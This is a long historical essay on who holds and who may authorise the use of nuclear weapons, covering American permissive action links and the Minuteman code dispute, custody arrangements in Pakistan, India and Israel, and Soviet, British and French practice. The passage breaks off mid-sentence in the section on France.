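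This went further than the Joint Committee wanted, even though its own report had called for locks on all weapons in NATO Europe. When the administration asked for $23.3 million for the locks, the committee worried about installing them everywhere before anyone had experience with them. Holifield told Lemnitzer that weapons on American ships, or entirely in American hands, did not need locks that might delay their use. He attributed the broad program partly to presidential advisers who wanted to treat all the allies alike. Diplomacy probably played a part, because an ally would find it easier to accept a lock if American units had one too. But Wiesner had listed unauthorized use by "our own" forces among the dangers, so Kennedy also had a security reason for including American units.

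Lemnitzer agreed that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. He worried more that American troops would be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications. He said that a device officials had rushed into service could leave the country "disarmed in effect".

Wiesner had already considered part of this objection. He wrote that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and that the number should be able to reach any unit that an order to fire could reach. That is a good answer if the government intends every unit to wait for an order, but it doesn't help a unit that has lost contact and has permission to fire anyway, as some commanders did under the predelegation orders Kennedy had left in force.

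During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission. In March 1963 the government gave the locks the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

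### How a PAL works

Before a typical nuclear weapon can explode, someone must unlock the PAL, the crew must signal that it intends to arm the weapon, and sensors must then detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as a missile warhead's acceleration and fall. The oldest PALs physically covered the place where the arming plug went, while later ones are switches inside the weapon that interrupt the arming circuit. The remaining steps cannot work until someone enters the code, but entering it does not fire the weapon.

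A PAL stops even a trained crew from arming a weapon without the right code. Safety devices, such as the switch that prevented a disaster at Goldsboro in 1961, protect against fires, crashes and stray electricity, and a trained crew can operate them without a code.

Any level of command can keep the code. If a distant headquarters has it, the people with the weapon must wait for a message, whereas if the American custodian on the base has it, they need only his cooperation. Wiesner presented this flexibility as an advantage, because in an emergency the government could give custodians the code and restore the readiness it had before the locks. For some weapons, two people each know half the code, so neither can unlock the weapon alone.

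Later PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong entries, and it must then go back to the factory before anyone can use it. Tampering with the more advanced versions has the same result. Engineers at the Livermore laboratory began working on self-disabling weapons in 1961, after concluding that the approach was more promising than building an indestructible lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it could work. This was a large step toward the last of Wiesner's aims, protection against seizure.

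The main types in American service by the 1980s were:

| Type | Typical weapons | Code | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Artillery shells, demolition charges, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | Three to five digits | Blocks access to a necessary part or control; some versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | Pershing missiles | Four digits | Electromechanical switch; the crew enters the code with a portable device |
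| Category B | Aircraft bombs | Four digits | The crew can operate it from the cockpit; later models limit wrong entries |
| Category D | Later bombs, Lance missiles, some artillery shells | Six digits | Accepts several codes, including some for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Later weapons | Twelve digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

With a Category D lock, one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the rest locked. A president could therefore permit a limited nuclear strike without making every weapon in Europe usable. Earlier locks gave less control over which weapons to unlock, because each weapon had only one code.

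The newer types spread slowly. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which engineers had intended as a stopgap on some bombs.

### Why some forces had locks before others

The case for locks was strongest where an ally could reach the weapons, so the program began in Europe. Even there, installation took much longer than Kennedy had planned. In 1974, when two NATO members (apparently Greece and Turkey) were close to war, the secretary of defense learned that many of the American tactical weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Installing the remaining locks took about two more years.

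Commanders resisted PALs for the reasons Lemnitzer had given. They came to accept the locks partly because they gave commanders more freedom. In a crisis, commanders could move weapons out of central stores, where an enemy could destroy or capture them together, without losing control over their use. PALs began as a restriction on the armed forces, but they made it easier to leave more weapons in military hands.

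No foreign troops were near the Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles in the United States, so the reason to lock them was that an American might launch them without permission. This worry was plausible. One general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of the command from 1957 to 1964, later said he used to worry about Power's stability and about how many weapons Power could launch.

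The government hesitated to put locks on Minuteman, the Air Force's main long-range missile. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials postponed a decision in August 1963 until they had a feasibility report. By about 1977, bombers and strategic missiles had use controls, some of them on the aircraft or the launch system instead of the weapon. Alert B-1 bombers, for example, took off with their PALs already unlocked, but the crew still needed a separate code to release the bombs.

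The Navy kept its weapons at sea without PALs for decades. Its vessels carried no foreign troops, and an enemy would have struggled to capture a weapon from a submarine. A submerged submarine is also hard to communicate with, and might never receive a code after an attack had destroyed the transmitters on land. The Navy instead relied on procedures that required several keys and the participation of much of the crew. It did use PALs on some weapons when they came ashore, and much later it added a separate control system to its missile submarines.

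These are good reasons for treating submarines differently, but most of them concern theft by outsiders or the risk of losing contact. Requiring many people to launch protects well against one deranged officer, but less well against a captain and crew who believe that a war has begun and that they ought to fire.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known allegation about these locks is that the Air Force made the one on the Minuteman missile useless. *Launch Codes for Dummies* (2004), a short item on Military.com, claimed that the secret unlock code was 00000000 and that "everyone" at the Strategic Air Command knew it.

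The claim came from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a prominent advocate of abolishing nuclear weapons. He served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, and was responsible for ten Minuteman missiles from an underground control center, with backup responsibility for forty more. Blair (2015) says that before 1977 crews had to set a panel to eight zeros before turning their launch keys, and that the missiles would not launch otherwise. In his view, the command cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorized launch.

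In 2013, press reports repeated the story, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military denied Dr. Bruce Blair's claim, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair stood by his account and pointed to the missile's unclassified technical manual. IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes* quotes the manual as saying that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. This supports part of his account by showing that the switches normally stood at zeros. It doesn't prove that zeros were the enabling code, since a combination lock can rest at zeros while its real combination is something else. The main evidence that zeros were the code is Blair's memory of what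 crews had to do.

His testimony still deserves considerable weight, because he operated the panel himself and described specifically how it worked. But he could speak from experience only about the early 1970s. Press reports dated the practice from 1962, which is hard to reconcile with the 1963 memorandum showing that officials had not yet decided whether Minuteman should have a PAL. The two sides directly contradict each other on the main point, and their published accounts do not settle it.

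### What a lock changes

A PAL, like the removable capsules of 1950, lets soldiers hold a weapon they cannot use alone. The AEC had to fly the capsules to the bombs, but a code can arrive by radio in moments. Leaders could therefore spread weapons across hundreds of bases and still withhold the ability to use them.

With a PAL on its bomb, the alert plane in Germany would have been no use to a pilot who took off without permission, as long as headquarters held the code. He could not have armed the bomb, and threatening the American guard would have gained him nothing. But if the guard's own unit held the code, the pilot would have needed only to persuade or overpower a few people nearby.

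The lock did not settle the legal dispute, because a locked bomb was still on a foreign aircraft. In September 1962, three months after Kennedy's order, Holifield was still complaining that American possession was a legal fiction, and he wanted Congress to change the law. He had a point, but locking the bomb made the pilot much less dangerous.

A PAL unlocks the weapon for anyone who has the code, whether that is the president or a general who received it in advance, whereas the AEC's civilians could at least have asked why someone wanted a bomb. Headquarters can also loosen control across a whole region by sending out the codes, and nobody watching the bases would see any change.

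Managing the codes well therefore matters as much as building a good lock. If Blair was right, the Minuteman crews had the missiles, the keys and the code, so the lock gave no protection against them. An inspector who checked only that the locks were in place would have missed the problem.

According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, and Strategic Command, the successor to the Strategic Air Command, now supply the Minuteman III codes to the president and the missile crews. This separates the crews from the people who produce the codes. But both organizations belong to the Defense Department, so the arrangement does not restore an agency outside the military establishment with its own part in releasing a weapon.

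## Custody in Pakistan, India and Israel

Pakistan's nuclear weapons program passed from civilian to military control, the reverse of what happened in the United States, where the Army built the first atomic bombs and then had to give them up to a civilian agency. The civilian leader Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's program in 1972, and the army has effectively directed it since overthrowing him in 1977. In India and Israel, civilian agencies under the prime minister built the weapons, and outside scholars think those agencies also kept the nuclear cores.

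None of these countries has published as much about its nuclear custody as the United States has. Pakistan publishes its laws but keeps its procedures secret. India has published a short summary of its doctrine, and Israel doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, complains that theories of nuclear command rest almost entirely on American experience because scholars had so little evidence from anywhere else. Outsiders have inferred much of what they believe about these three arsenals, sometimes from a single source.

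### How Pakistan's army came to run the program

The most detailed public account of Pakistan's system is *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019) by Feroz Hassan Khan, a former brigadier in the Pakistani army. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and a laboratory named after the engineer A. Q. Khan developed the weapons. From 1977 both organizations answered to General Zia-ul-Haq, who was both president and army chief. After Zia died in 1988, a civilian president supervised the program together with the army chief, and the elected prime ministers had only nominal control.

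In July 1993 Pakistan's president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, lost a power struggle with the prime minister, and both men resigned. Before leaving, Khan handed all nuclear matters to the army chief, General Abdul Waheed. Voters elected a new government that autumn, but the army chief kept the program, and Khan's elected successors never recovered it. Truman, by contrast, released bombs to the Air Force under a power Congress had given him, and he could have taken them back.

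The record of Pakistan's scientists made it harder to argue for civilian custody. In the country's worst known breach, A. Q. Khan, the head of a weapons laboratory, illicitly transferred nuclear materials, technology and expertise to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The government needed several years after the 1998 nuclear tests to bring the program under proper oversight. Khan's case counts against the argument American scientists made in 1946 that civilians would be the safer guardians of atomic energy, but it doesn't show that soldiers were safer, because generals had been directing Pakistan's program for most of that time.

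### Who holds Pakistan's weapons, and who may order their use

The Strategic Plans Division, a military organization that began work in early 1999, runs almost everything nuclear in Pakistan, from weapon development and budgets to storage and war plans. A three-star army general heads it, and more than a hundred officers from the three services work under him. According to Feroz Hassan Khan, its security force guards the warheads in peacetime, while the army, navy and air force keep the missiles and aircraft in their own garrisons and train with them there. Pakistan therefore separates the holder of the warhead from the unit that would fire it, as the United States did at its National Guard missile sites, but the holder and the unit both belong to the military.

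Pakistan's National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and senior officers, holds the right to order nuclear use. General Pervez Musharraf, then the country's ruler, announced the committee in February 2000 and gave it a legal basis in an ordinance of December 2007. *President to head Command Authority*, a report from the time in the newspaper Dawn, quotes the ordinance as giving the committee "complete command and control" over the development, production and use of nuclear technology. The president was chairman and the prime minister vice-chairman. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, lists the other members as four cabinet ministers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and the heads of the three services.

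Musharraf's civilian successor, Asif Ali Zardari, handed the chair of the National Command Authority to the prime minister, and Parliament turned the ordinance into the National Command Authority Act of 2010. Formally, an elected civilian chairs the body that decides on nuclear use, and by Feroz Hassan Khan's count five civilians sit on it with four military chiefs.

He doubts that this gives the prime minister real command. From 2008 to 2013 the prime minister held the chair but had little political power of his own, because Zardari still made the national decisions. Nawaz Sharif's party promised in 2013 to reform the system but left it unchanged for five years. The law also lets the chairman delegate his powers. The 2007 ordinance allowed him to give "all or any" of them to the general who heads the Strategic Plans Division or to anyone else he thought appropriate, and Feroz Hassan Khan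 reads the 2010 Act as allowing delegation to that general or to the chairman of the joint chiefs. A prime minister could thus legally hand the decision to a soldier. It is not publicly known whether one has ever done so.

### Pakistan's barriers, and the trouble with short-range weapons

In peacetime, Pakistan's main physical safeguard is keeping its warheads in guarded storage, apart from the missiles. Officials also claim firm central control over the warheads. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who has studied the system, writes that the warheads "likely" have codes built in at assembly, which the Strategic Plans Division would release after a decision by the National Command Authority, and that two or three people would have to act together. But he thinks Pakistan probably lacks locks as good as the American and Soviet ones. Since even Khan is not certain about the codes, outsiders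 should not treat them as established.

Separate storage is reasonable if war comes with some warning. During the ten-month standoff of 2001 and 2002, India took a long time to mobilize, and Pakistan could have assembled its weapons in the meantime. The Indian army then began planning for a quick, limited invasion with little or no warning, an idea known as Cold Start. Pakistan responded in 2011 by introducing Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometers.

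A missile with such a short range has to be near the front to be useful, so its warhead has to leave storage early. Once the warhead, launcher and crew are together in the path of an Indian advance, the code, if the weapon has one, is the last physical barrier to firing it. A crew cut off from headquarters might never receive that code, as Lemnitzer had warned about American weapons in Europe.

Feroz Hassan Khan describes three things Pakistan could do in a crisis:

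- send out complete weapons with partial advance permission, and rely on good communications to prevent an unauthorized launch;
- send out the parts separately, and assemble them at the launch site when the National Command Authority gives the order;
- leave everything in peacetime storage.

He considers the second highly unlikely, since a surprise attack could come while the weapons are unassembled. The third is the safest but would weaken Nasr's deterrent effect. So he expects the system to move toward partial predelegation, in which the officers who physically hold the weapons would have standing instructions for a breakdown in communications. Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority will keep central control of every weapon, including the short-range ones, in all conditions of war. But he also reports that their contingency plans include some form of organized predelegation.

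Standing instructions of this kind would be hard to write. In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, named four developments that could lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons: loss of territory, destruction of its forces, economic strangulation and domestic instability caused from outside. An officer cut off from headquarters might see the first two happening around him, but he could hardly judge how much of the country or the army was gone, and he would know nothing about the other two.

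Submarines could make the problem worse. Pakistan tested a cruise missile from a submerged platform in 2017, but as of 2019 its navy had not decided whether nuclear-armed submarines would patrol continuously or stay in port.

### What the 27th Amendment changed

On 13 November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) contains three changes that affect nuclear command:

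- The army chief is also Chief of the Defense Forces, a new post.
- The post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee ceased to exist on 27 November 2025. The Strategic Plans Division had worked under that chairman.
- A new officer, the Commander of the National Strategic Command, must come from the army. The prime minister appoints him on the army chief's recommendation.

The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), passed alongside it, gives this commander a renewable three-year term and bars the courts from reviewing his appointment. A prime minister could presumably reject a candidate, but could not appoint someone the army chief had not recommended.

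The amendment also protects the current army chief, Asim Munir, who is a field marshal. Field marshals keep their rank and uniform for life, have the same immunity from prosecution as the president, and can lose office only through the procedure for removing a president, which requires a two-thirds vote of Parliament.

Commentators disagreed about how this affected nuclear command. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), Munir would have full command over the Strategic Plans Division. An opinion article in Asia Times responded to similar claims by noting that the prime minister still chaired the National Command Authority and that the amendment did not give any military officer the authority to use nuclear weapons.

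The amendment's text supports Asia Times on use authority. It names neither the National Command Authority nor the Strategic Plans Division, and it does not define what the National Strategic Command does. But the article treated the rest as organizational tidying, and that view became harder to maintain in August 2026. The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026) reports that both houses passed two further bills on the 20th.

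The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces every reference to the chairman of the joint chiefs in the 2010 Act with the army chief, backdated to the day the chairman's post ceased to exist. If Feroz Hassan Khan describes the 2010 Act correctly, the army chief becomes the officer above the Strategic Plans Division and one of the people to whom the prime minister may delegate nuclear powers. The bill also gives the new strategic commander a seat on the National Command Authority and deletes an existing one, apparently the army chief's old seat, which he no longer needs. The authority would still have four military members, including the army chief and a general he had recommended.

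The second, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), gives the army chief operational command of all the armed forces and makes him responsible to the federal government for it. He may retire or retain any officer except those whom the president or prime minister appoints under the constitution. He could therefore use this power on the strategic commander's subordinates, but not to dismiss the commander. The bill overrides any conflicting law. In theory this could include the law that gives the National Command Authority its powers, though Parliament amended that law on the same day and presumably meant it to keep working.

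The government's stated reason was closer cooperation between the services, and it cited their performance against India in 2025. Dr Mazari, an analyst quoted in Dawn, warned of "festering resentments" in the air force and navy if an army officer controlled their promotions. An army general would also oversee both services' nuclear forces.

The bills leave the Pakistani prime minister's formal authority over nuclear use unchanged. Previously, the chief nuclear administrator and the army chief were different officers who both sat on the committee, so one could at least have contradicted the other in front of the prime minister. Under the bills, the army chief holds both posts, and the other general who knows the arsenal best owes his job to the army chief.

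### India: a divided weapon under a civilian committee

India's Department of Atomic Energy has reported directly to the prime minister since the 1950s. Its scientists made the nuclear devices that India tested in 1974 and 1998. The government's defense research organization, also run by civilian scientists, worked on the rest of the weapon and on the missiles. The armed forces had little say in either decision to test.

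In India, custody seems to have stayed with the organizations that make the weapons. In the usual scholarly account, the Department of Atomic Energy holds the nuclear cores, the defense research organization holds the other warhead parts, and the armed forces hold the aircraft and missiles. The Indian government has never confirmed this, and the account may be out of date for some weapons. If it is right, India's arrangement resembles the American one of 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear cores and the Air Force had the bomb casings.

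India's government has been open about who may order nuclear use. On 4 January 2003 the Cabinet Committee on Security announced a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is the only body that can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, advises the Political Council and carries out its orders. India leaves the decision to a council of politicians, unlike Pakistan, whose committee includes both ministers and military chiefs.

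The committee also created the Strategic Forces Command, under a senior officer, to "manage and administer" the nuclear forces. This gave the military a permanent part in nuclear operations, but the announcement did not specify who would keep the warheads. It disclosed that the committee had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation but did not describe them, so outsiders don't know whether any officer could order a nuclear strike if the political leaders were dead.

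India can tolerate a slow system more easily than Pakistan can. Feroz Hassan Khan notes that India's conventional forces are stronger than those of most of its neighbors, except China, which allows it a more relaxed nuclear posture with more emphasis on political control. India has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces need to survive an attack and then retaliate, which they could still do after spending a few hours assembling bombs. The argument about speed that helped end AEC custody is therefore weaker in India. It would become stronger if India dropped the promise, and Khan reports that Indian officials and strategists have hinted at qualifying the promise and at striking Pakistan preemptively.

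New weapons threaten separate custody more directly. In January 2015 India first fired its long-range Agni-V missile from a canister, a sealed tube in which crews store, move and launch the missile. Analysts infer that India mounts the warhead before closing the tube, because opening it in the field would lose the time the canister saves. If so, the Department of Atomic Energy cannot keep the core of a canistered missile's warhead in separate custody, just as the AEC could not with a sealed-pit weapon.

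Submarines make it even harder to keep weapons with a separate custodian on land. In November 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India's first nuclear-armed submarine, the Arihant, had completed a deterrence patrol, and a second joined the navy in 2024. A submarine can retaliate only with what it has on board, so one on a real deterrence patrol would need complete weapons. India could put a civilian custodian on the boat, as the AEC once did on American ships, or rely on codes sent from shore. The government describes its control as strictly political but has not said which method it uses, or whether a captain who lost contact would be physically able to fire.

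Feroz Hassan Khan thinks that neither country will keep its arsenal undeployed in peacetime for much longer, because of canisters and submarines. India's scientists might then lose custody of the weapons most ready to fire, while India kept its civilian committee and its ban on military decisions about nuclear use.

### Israel: custody under official silence

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no official policy on who holds them. It began building its reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s with French help, under Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion. The Israel Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, answers to the prime minister.

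*Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen 2013) is the fullest attempt to work out how Israeli custody functioned. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, estimates that in October 1973 Israel had ten to twenty bombs, roughly of the Nagasaki type and mostly meant to be dropped from aircraft. He assumes that they were unassembled and that the civilian agency, not the army, kept the cores in a special facility. A small trained team would have needed half a day or more to assemble and arm a bomb. He presents all of this as plausible speculation.

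Israel may also have had a "double key" that required both the prime minister and the defense minister to approve any activation of the weapons. Cohen presumes that Israel developed something of the kind and that it was still rudimentary in 1973. Such an arrangement would be unusual because two civilian politicians would check each other, whereas an American president does not need another politician's approval. Nobody outside the government knows what either minister could do alone, or when they had to consult the rest of the cabinet.

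### Meir and Dayan, 7 October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By the next afternoon Moshe Dayan, the defense minister and a former general, had visited both fronts and thought the country might be destroyed. The official minutes of a meeting that day in Prime Minister Golda Meir's office record him saying that the fight was over "the entire land of Israel". The minutes end at 4:20 p.m., when the formal meeting ended and most of the staff left.

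Meir stayed behind with Dayan and two other ministers, Yigal Allon and Yisrael Galili. Galili's aide, Arnan Azaryahu, is the source for what followed. Dayan reportedly proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration, an explosion that would hit no target, to save half a day if Israel later needed one. He had arranged for Shalheveth Freier, the head of the atomic agency, to come and explain the details, but Freier never gave the briefing. Galili and Allon objected. According to a passage from Cohen's New York Times article quoted on a blog by the editor of The Middle East Journal (2013), Meir told Dayan to "forget it", and he replied that he was unconvinced but respected her decision.

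Cohen calls this the only credible testimony from a named Israeli witness about a nuclear discussion in the war cabinet. Earlier stories had mostly relied on anonymous sources. Time magazine claimed in 1976 that Meir had ordered 13 bombs armed, and the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that Israel had used a nuclear alert to blackmail Washington into sending weapons. Freier and another senior official publicly denied Hersh's version, though both had reasons to protect the secret.

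Azaryahu's account also has weaknesses. Cohen describes him as an eyewitness, but Ynetnews' *Dayan to Golda* reports that he was waiting outside the office and that Galili told him about the exchange later. He gave the interview in 2008, when he was about 90, 35 years after the events. He could not remember the date, which Cohen worked out, and the minutes show that he was wrong about some of what happened at the formal meeting. Israelis argued heatedly about the interview when it appeared in 2013, and Raz still called the affair "reputed" in the title of his 2014 paper, *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*.

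Even so, Dayan probably did ask, and Meir probably refused. Galili told Azaryahu about the exchange within minutes, it was memorable, and the written record of the meeting confirms both Dayan's despair and the moment when the note-takers left. But the testimony can't show that Israel took no nuclear steps during the war. William Quandt, a White House official at the time, later confirmed that American intelligence had seen signs of an alert involving Israel's Jericho missiles, and Ynetnews mentions minor actions relating to nuclear weapons.

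If Cohen is right about the cores, custody affected how the request came about. Dayan ran the armed forces, but he needed the civilian agency, which worked for Meir, to begin the preparations. When she refused, the bombs stayed unassembled. If the air force had held finished weapons, her refusal would have been only an order to leave them alone. The episode was also a dispute between two civilian ministers, and the army's chief of staff had left the room before Dayan made his proposal.

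Almost nothing is known about what has changed since. Foreign analysts widely believe that Israeli submarines can carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles. If the submarines go to sea with these missiles, the navy must have custody of some complete weapons, and Israel has the same problem as India.

### The three systems compared

The prime minister formally or apparently heads nuclear decision-making in all three countries, but the people who hold the weapons answer to different superiors. In India and Israel, the reported custodians of the weapons' cores work directly for the prime minister. Pakistan's prime minister has to go through the army to get access to any weapon, and would have to rely on the army's generals to find out whether they had obeyed.

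| | Pakistan | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the weapons? | Two scientific organizations, under army direction from 1977 | Civilian scientists under the prime minister | A civilian program under the prime minister (scholarly account; Israel does not confirm it) |
| Who holds them? | The Strategic Plans Division, a military body, holds the warheads; the services hold the missiles and aircraft | Scientific agencies reportedly hold the cores and other warhead parts; the services hold the missiles and aircraft | The civilian atomic agency probably held the cores in 1973; present custody unknown |
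| Who may order use? | The National Command Authority, under the prime minister (official); delegation to officers appears legal | The Political Council, under the prime minister (official); alternate chains of command secret | The prime minister, perhaps jointly with the defense minister (inferred) |
| What barriers exist? | Separate storage; codes likely but unconfirmed | Separate parts for older weapons (inferred); locks unknown | Unassembled bombs in 1973 and a "double key" (both inferred); present barriers unknown |
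| What has changed? | Short-range missiles since 2011; more power for the army chief since November 2025 | A military nuclear command since 2003; canisters and submarines since the 2010s | Possibly nuclear-armed submarines (unconfirmed) |

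## Custody in the Soviet Union, Russia, Britain, France and China

By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, none of them left finished weapons with a civilian agency for long, unlike the United States and, reportedly, India and Israel. Soldiers or security police apparently held them from the start. American civilian custody in the late 1940s was therefore unusual. The system that replaced it, in which the armed forces hold the weapons and a political leader decides on their use, is much more common.

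Soviet, French and Chinese leaders had nuclear weapons guarded, stored or inspected by people outside the units that would fire them, but not by a civilian agency. Britain relied more on trusting its officers.

### The Soviet security police

Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under a committee chaired by Lavrenti Beria. Beria ran the NKVD, the security police that later became the KGB, and police generals held key management posts in the project's institutes and factories, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in a CIA journal. The Soviet army had to get the bomb from this police-run organization, unlike the American army, which had built the bomb itself and then had to give it up.

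Slocombe's statement that the KGB physically controlled the first Soviet weapons is therefore plausible, but it is less clear when that control ended. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, cites a 1974 book on the KGB that says its custody ended in the late 1960s. According to the book, the military had by then persuaded the leadership that using atomic weapons in a struggle inside the country would be impractical. If so, Soviet leaders had kept warheads from the army partly because they feared a coup or a civil war.

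Other evidence suggests that by the early 1960s the KGB only guarded the weapons. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain from 1960 to 1962, reported that elite KGB troops guarded the depots, but that the depots belonged to the defense ministry's artillery directorate. An informant told the CIA (1963) that this directorate was responsible for storing and transporting warheads, and that one of its generals coordinated the security of the sites with the KGB. The informant may have been Penkovsky himself, in which case both reports come from one witness. Still, a 1965 American intelligence estimate also described the defense ministry as running the depots.

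For roughly the first decade, the Soviet Union stored all its warheads apart from their launchers. According to the 1965 estimate, many of the army's warheads were far from the units that would use them, and a depot would probably need the ministry's authorization to release any. Depots for the air force and the missile forces were on the same bases as the bombers and launchers, but they too belonged to the ministry. This resembled AEC custody at American bomber bases in 1955, except that the Soviet custodians were soldiers.

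### The 12th Main Directorate

The 12th Main Directorate, a specialized part of the defense ministry, has custody of Russia's nuclear weapons today. It began in 1947 as a department that studied American nuclear weapons, and after the first Soviet test in 1949 the ministry expanded it to handle testing and storage. In 1959 it joined the new Strategic Rocket Forces, which put the custodian under the same command as the long-range missiles. The ministry took it back in 1974. It is unclear how the directorate shared the work with the artillery directorate in the early 1960s.

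Civilians still make the warheads. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007), the nuclear agency Rosatom hands them to the directorate and takes them back for dismantling at the end of their service. In between, the directorate moves and services the warheads and runs the central depots. The armed services have their own depots closer to their forces, but Handler reports that the directorate sets the security standards for the weapons they hold and inspects nuclear sites. The directorate's head said in 1998 that it had about 30,000 servicemen, 45 percent of them officers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *12th Main Directorate*, the warheads are very well protected in storage and most vulnerable to theft in transit.

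By the end of the Soviet period, long-range missiles on land and in submarines had their warheads attached, as did some naval weapons at sea. Warheads for the army, the air force and most air defense units stayed in storage. As the country broke up, the government brought its short-range weapons back to Russia, finishing by mid-1992. It then moved most of those near the front lines in Russia to larger depots. The directorate's chief reportedly said that every storage site was full. The American transfers of 1950 to 1967 had gone in the opposite direction, from a central custodian to the bases.

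### Who could order a Soviet or Russian launch

In the Soviet period, the leaders of the Communist Party held the authority to use nuclear weapons. The general secretary would have acted as supreme commander, but outsiders never established how many of his colleagues had to agree. Russia's president has held the authority since December 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev handed the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin.

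*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book on the Russian arsenal, pieces together the launch procedure from a few published accounts, mainly one by Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer. It warns that there is almost no public information about the system. In its reconstruction, a response to an attack goes like this:

1. The supreme commander gives a preliminary command, which connects the parts of the communications system so that it can carry a launch order.
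2. Satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, and the early-warning center sends a "missile attack" signal.
3. The supreme commander decides whether to strike back, with advice from the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. The General Staff's command post sends the crews a launch order, together with the codes that release the weapons.

Without the attack signal, the supreme commander could not issue a launch order. To strike first, he and the defense minister would have to tell the staff at the central command post to generate the signal by hand. If this is right, a Russian president, unlike an American one, cannot start a nuclear war alone. This arrangement resembles the American proposal to have another cabinet official certify some orders, and it has the same weakness, since the president chooses the official who must agree.

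The arrangement also depends on the minister's loyalty. In August 1991 the Soviet defense minister, one of the men meant to act as a check on Gorbachev, joined the head of the KGB in a coup against him. The plotters held Gorbachev at his vacation house in Crimea and cut off his communications. For about three days he probably could not have given the order the system required.

The system also allowed for the leader's death. A central or reserve command post could launch with its own codes if three conditions held: the supreme commander had already given permission, the post's equipment confirmed that it had lost contact with him, and detectors had recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. This was a form of predelegation, but stricter than Eisenhower's orders to the Atlantic Command, because lost contact alone was not enough. Engineers had also planned a backup system, Perimeter,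 that would send launch orders automatically unless somebody stopped it. The chapter concludes that the government never deployed the automatic version because it might be impossible to stop, and kept Perimeter as a reserve channel that a person has to activate.

### Britain: officers, a safe and a letter

Britain's first atomic bombs went to a Royal Air Force station in November 1953. The RAF held both the cores and the casings, which it stored in separate buildings at its depots. The Royal Navy's missile submarines took over the main nuclear role in 1969. The navy has operated the whole force since the RAF retired its last bombs in 1998. Only the prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister has named, may authorize its use.

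British governments have relied on discipline more than on locks. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended fitting permissive action links. The navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. Until 1998 the RAF armed its bombs with a cylindrical key like those used for bicycle locks. On a missile submarine, several people must cooperate to fire. They check that the order is genuine but do not need a code from shore to unlock the weapons.

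Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and each boat keeps its copy in a safe. The commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government. He reportedly checks several things first, including whether the BBC is still broadcasting. The prime minister's options are said to include telling the commander to retaliate, telling him not to, putting the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the decision to him. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

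These letters cover a much narrower case than Eisenhower's instructions, which also applied when the president was alive but out of reach. However, a letter that told the commander to use his own judgment would give him more freedom than those instructions did. The letters also do not physically prevent a launch, since the crew could fire without reading them. Britain may be able to accept this because it normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so it has to trust far fewer people than the United States did when its weapons were on hundreds of bases.

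### France: gendarmes beside the bombers

In 1964 French Mirage IV bombers went on nuclear alert for the first time, and the government assigned gendarmes to watch over their weapons. The gendarmerie is a military force that polices much of France. Its legal duties still include helping to control and secure nuclear weapons (Gendarmerie nationale, 2024).

The air force and the navy hold the weapons and would fire them. The gendarmes belong to a separate system called government control. In 2014 a budget report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, quoted the three things that French regulations require this system to guarantee to the president:

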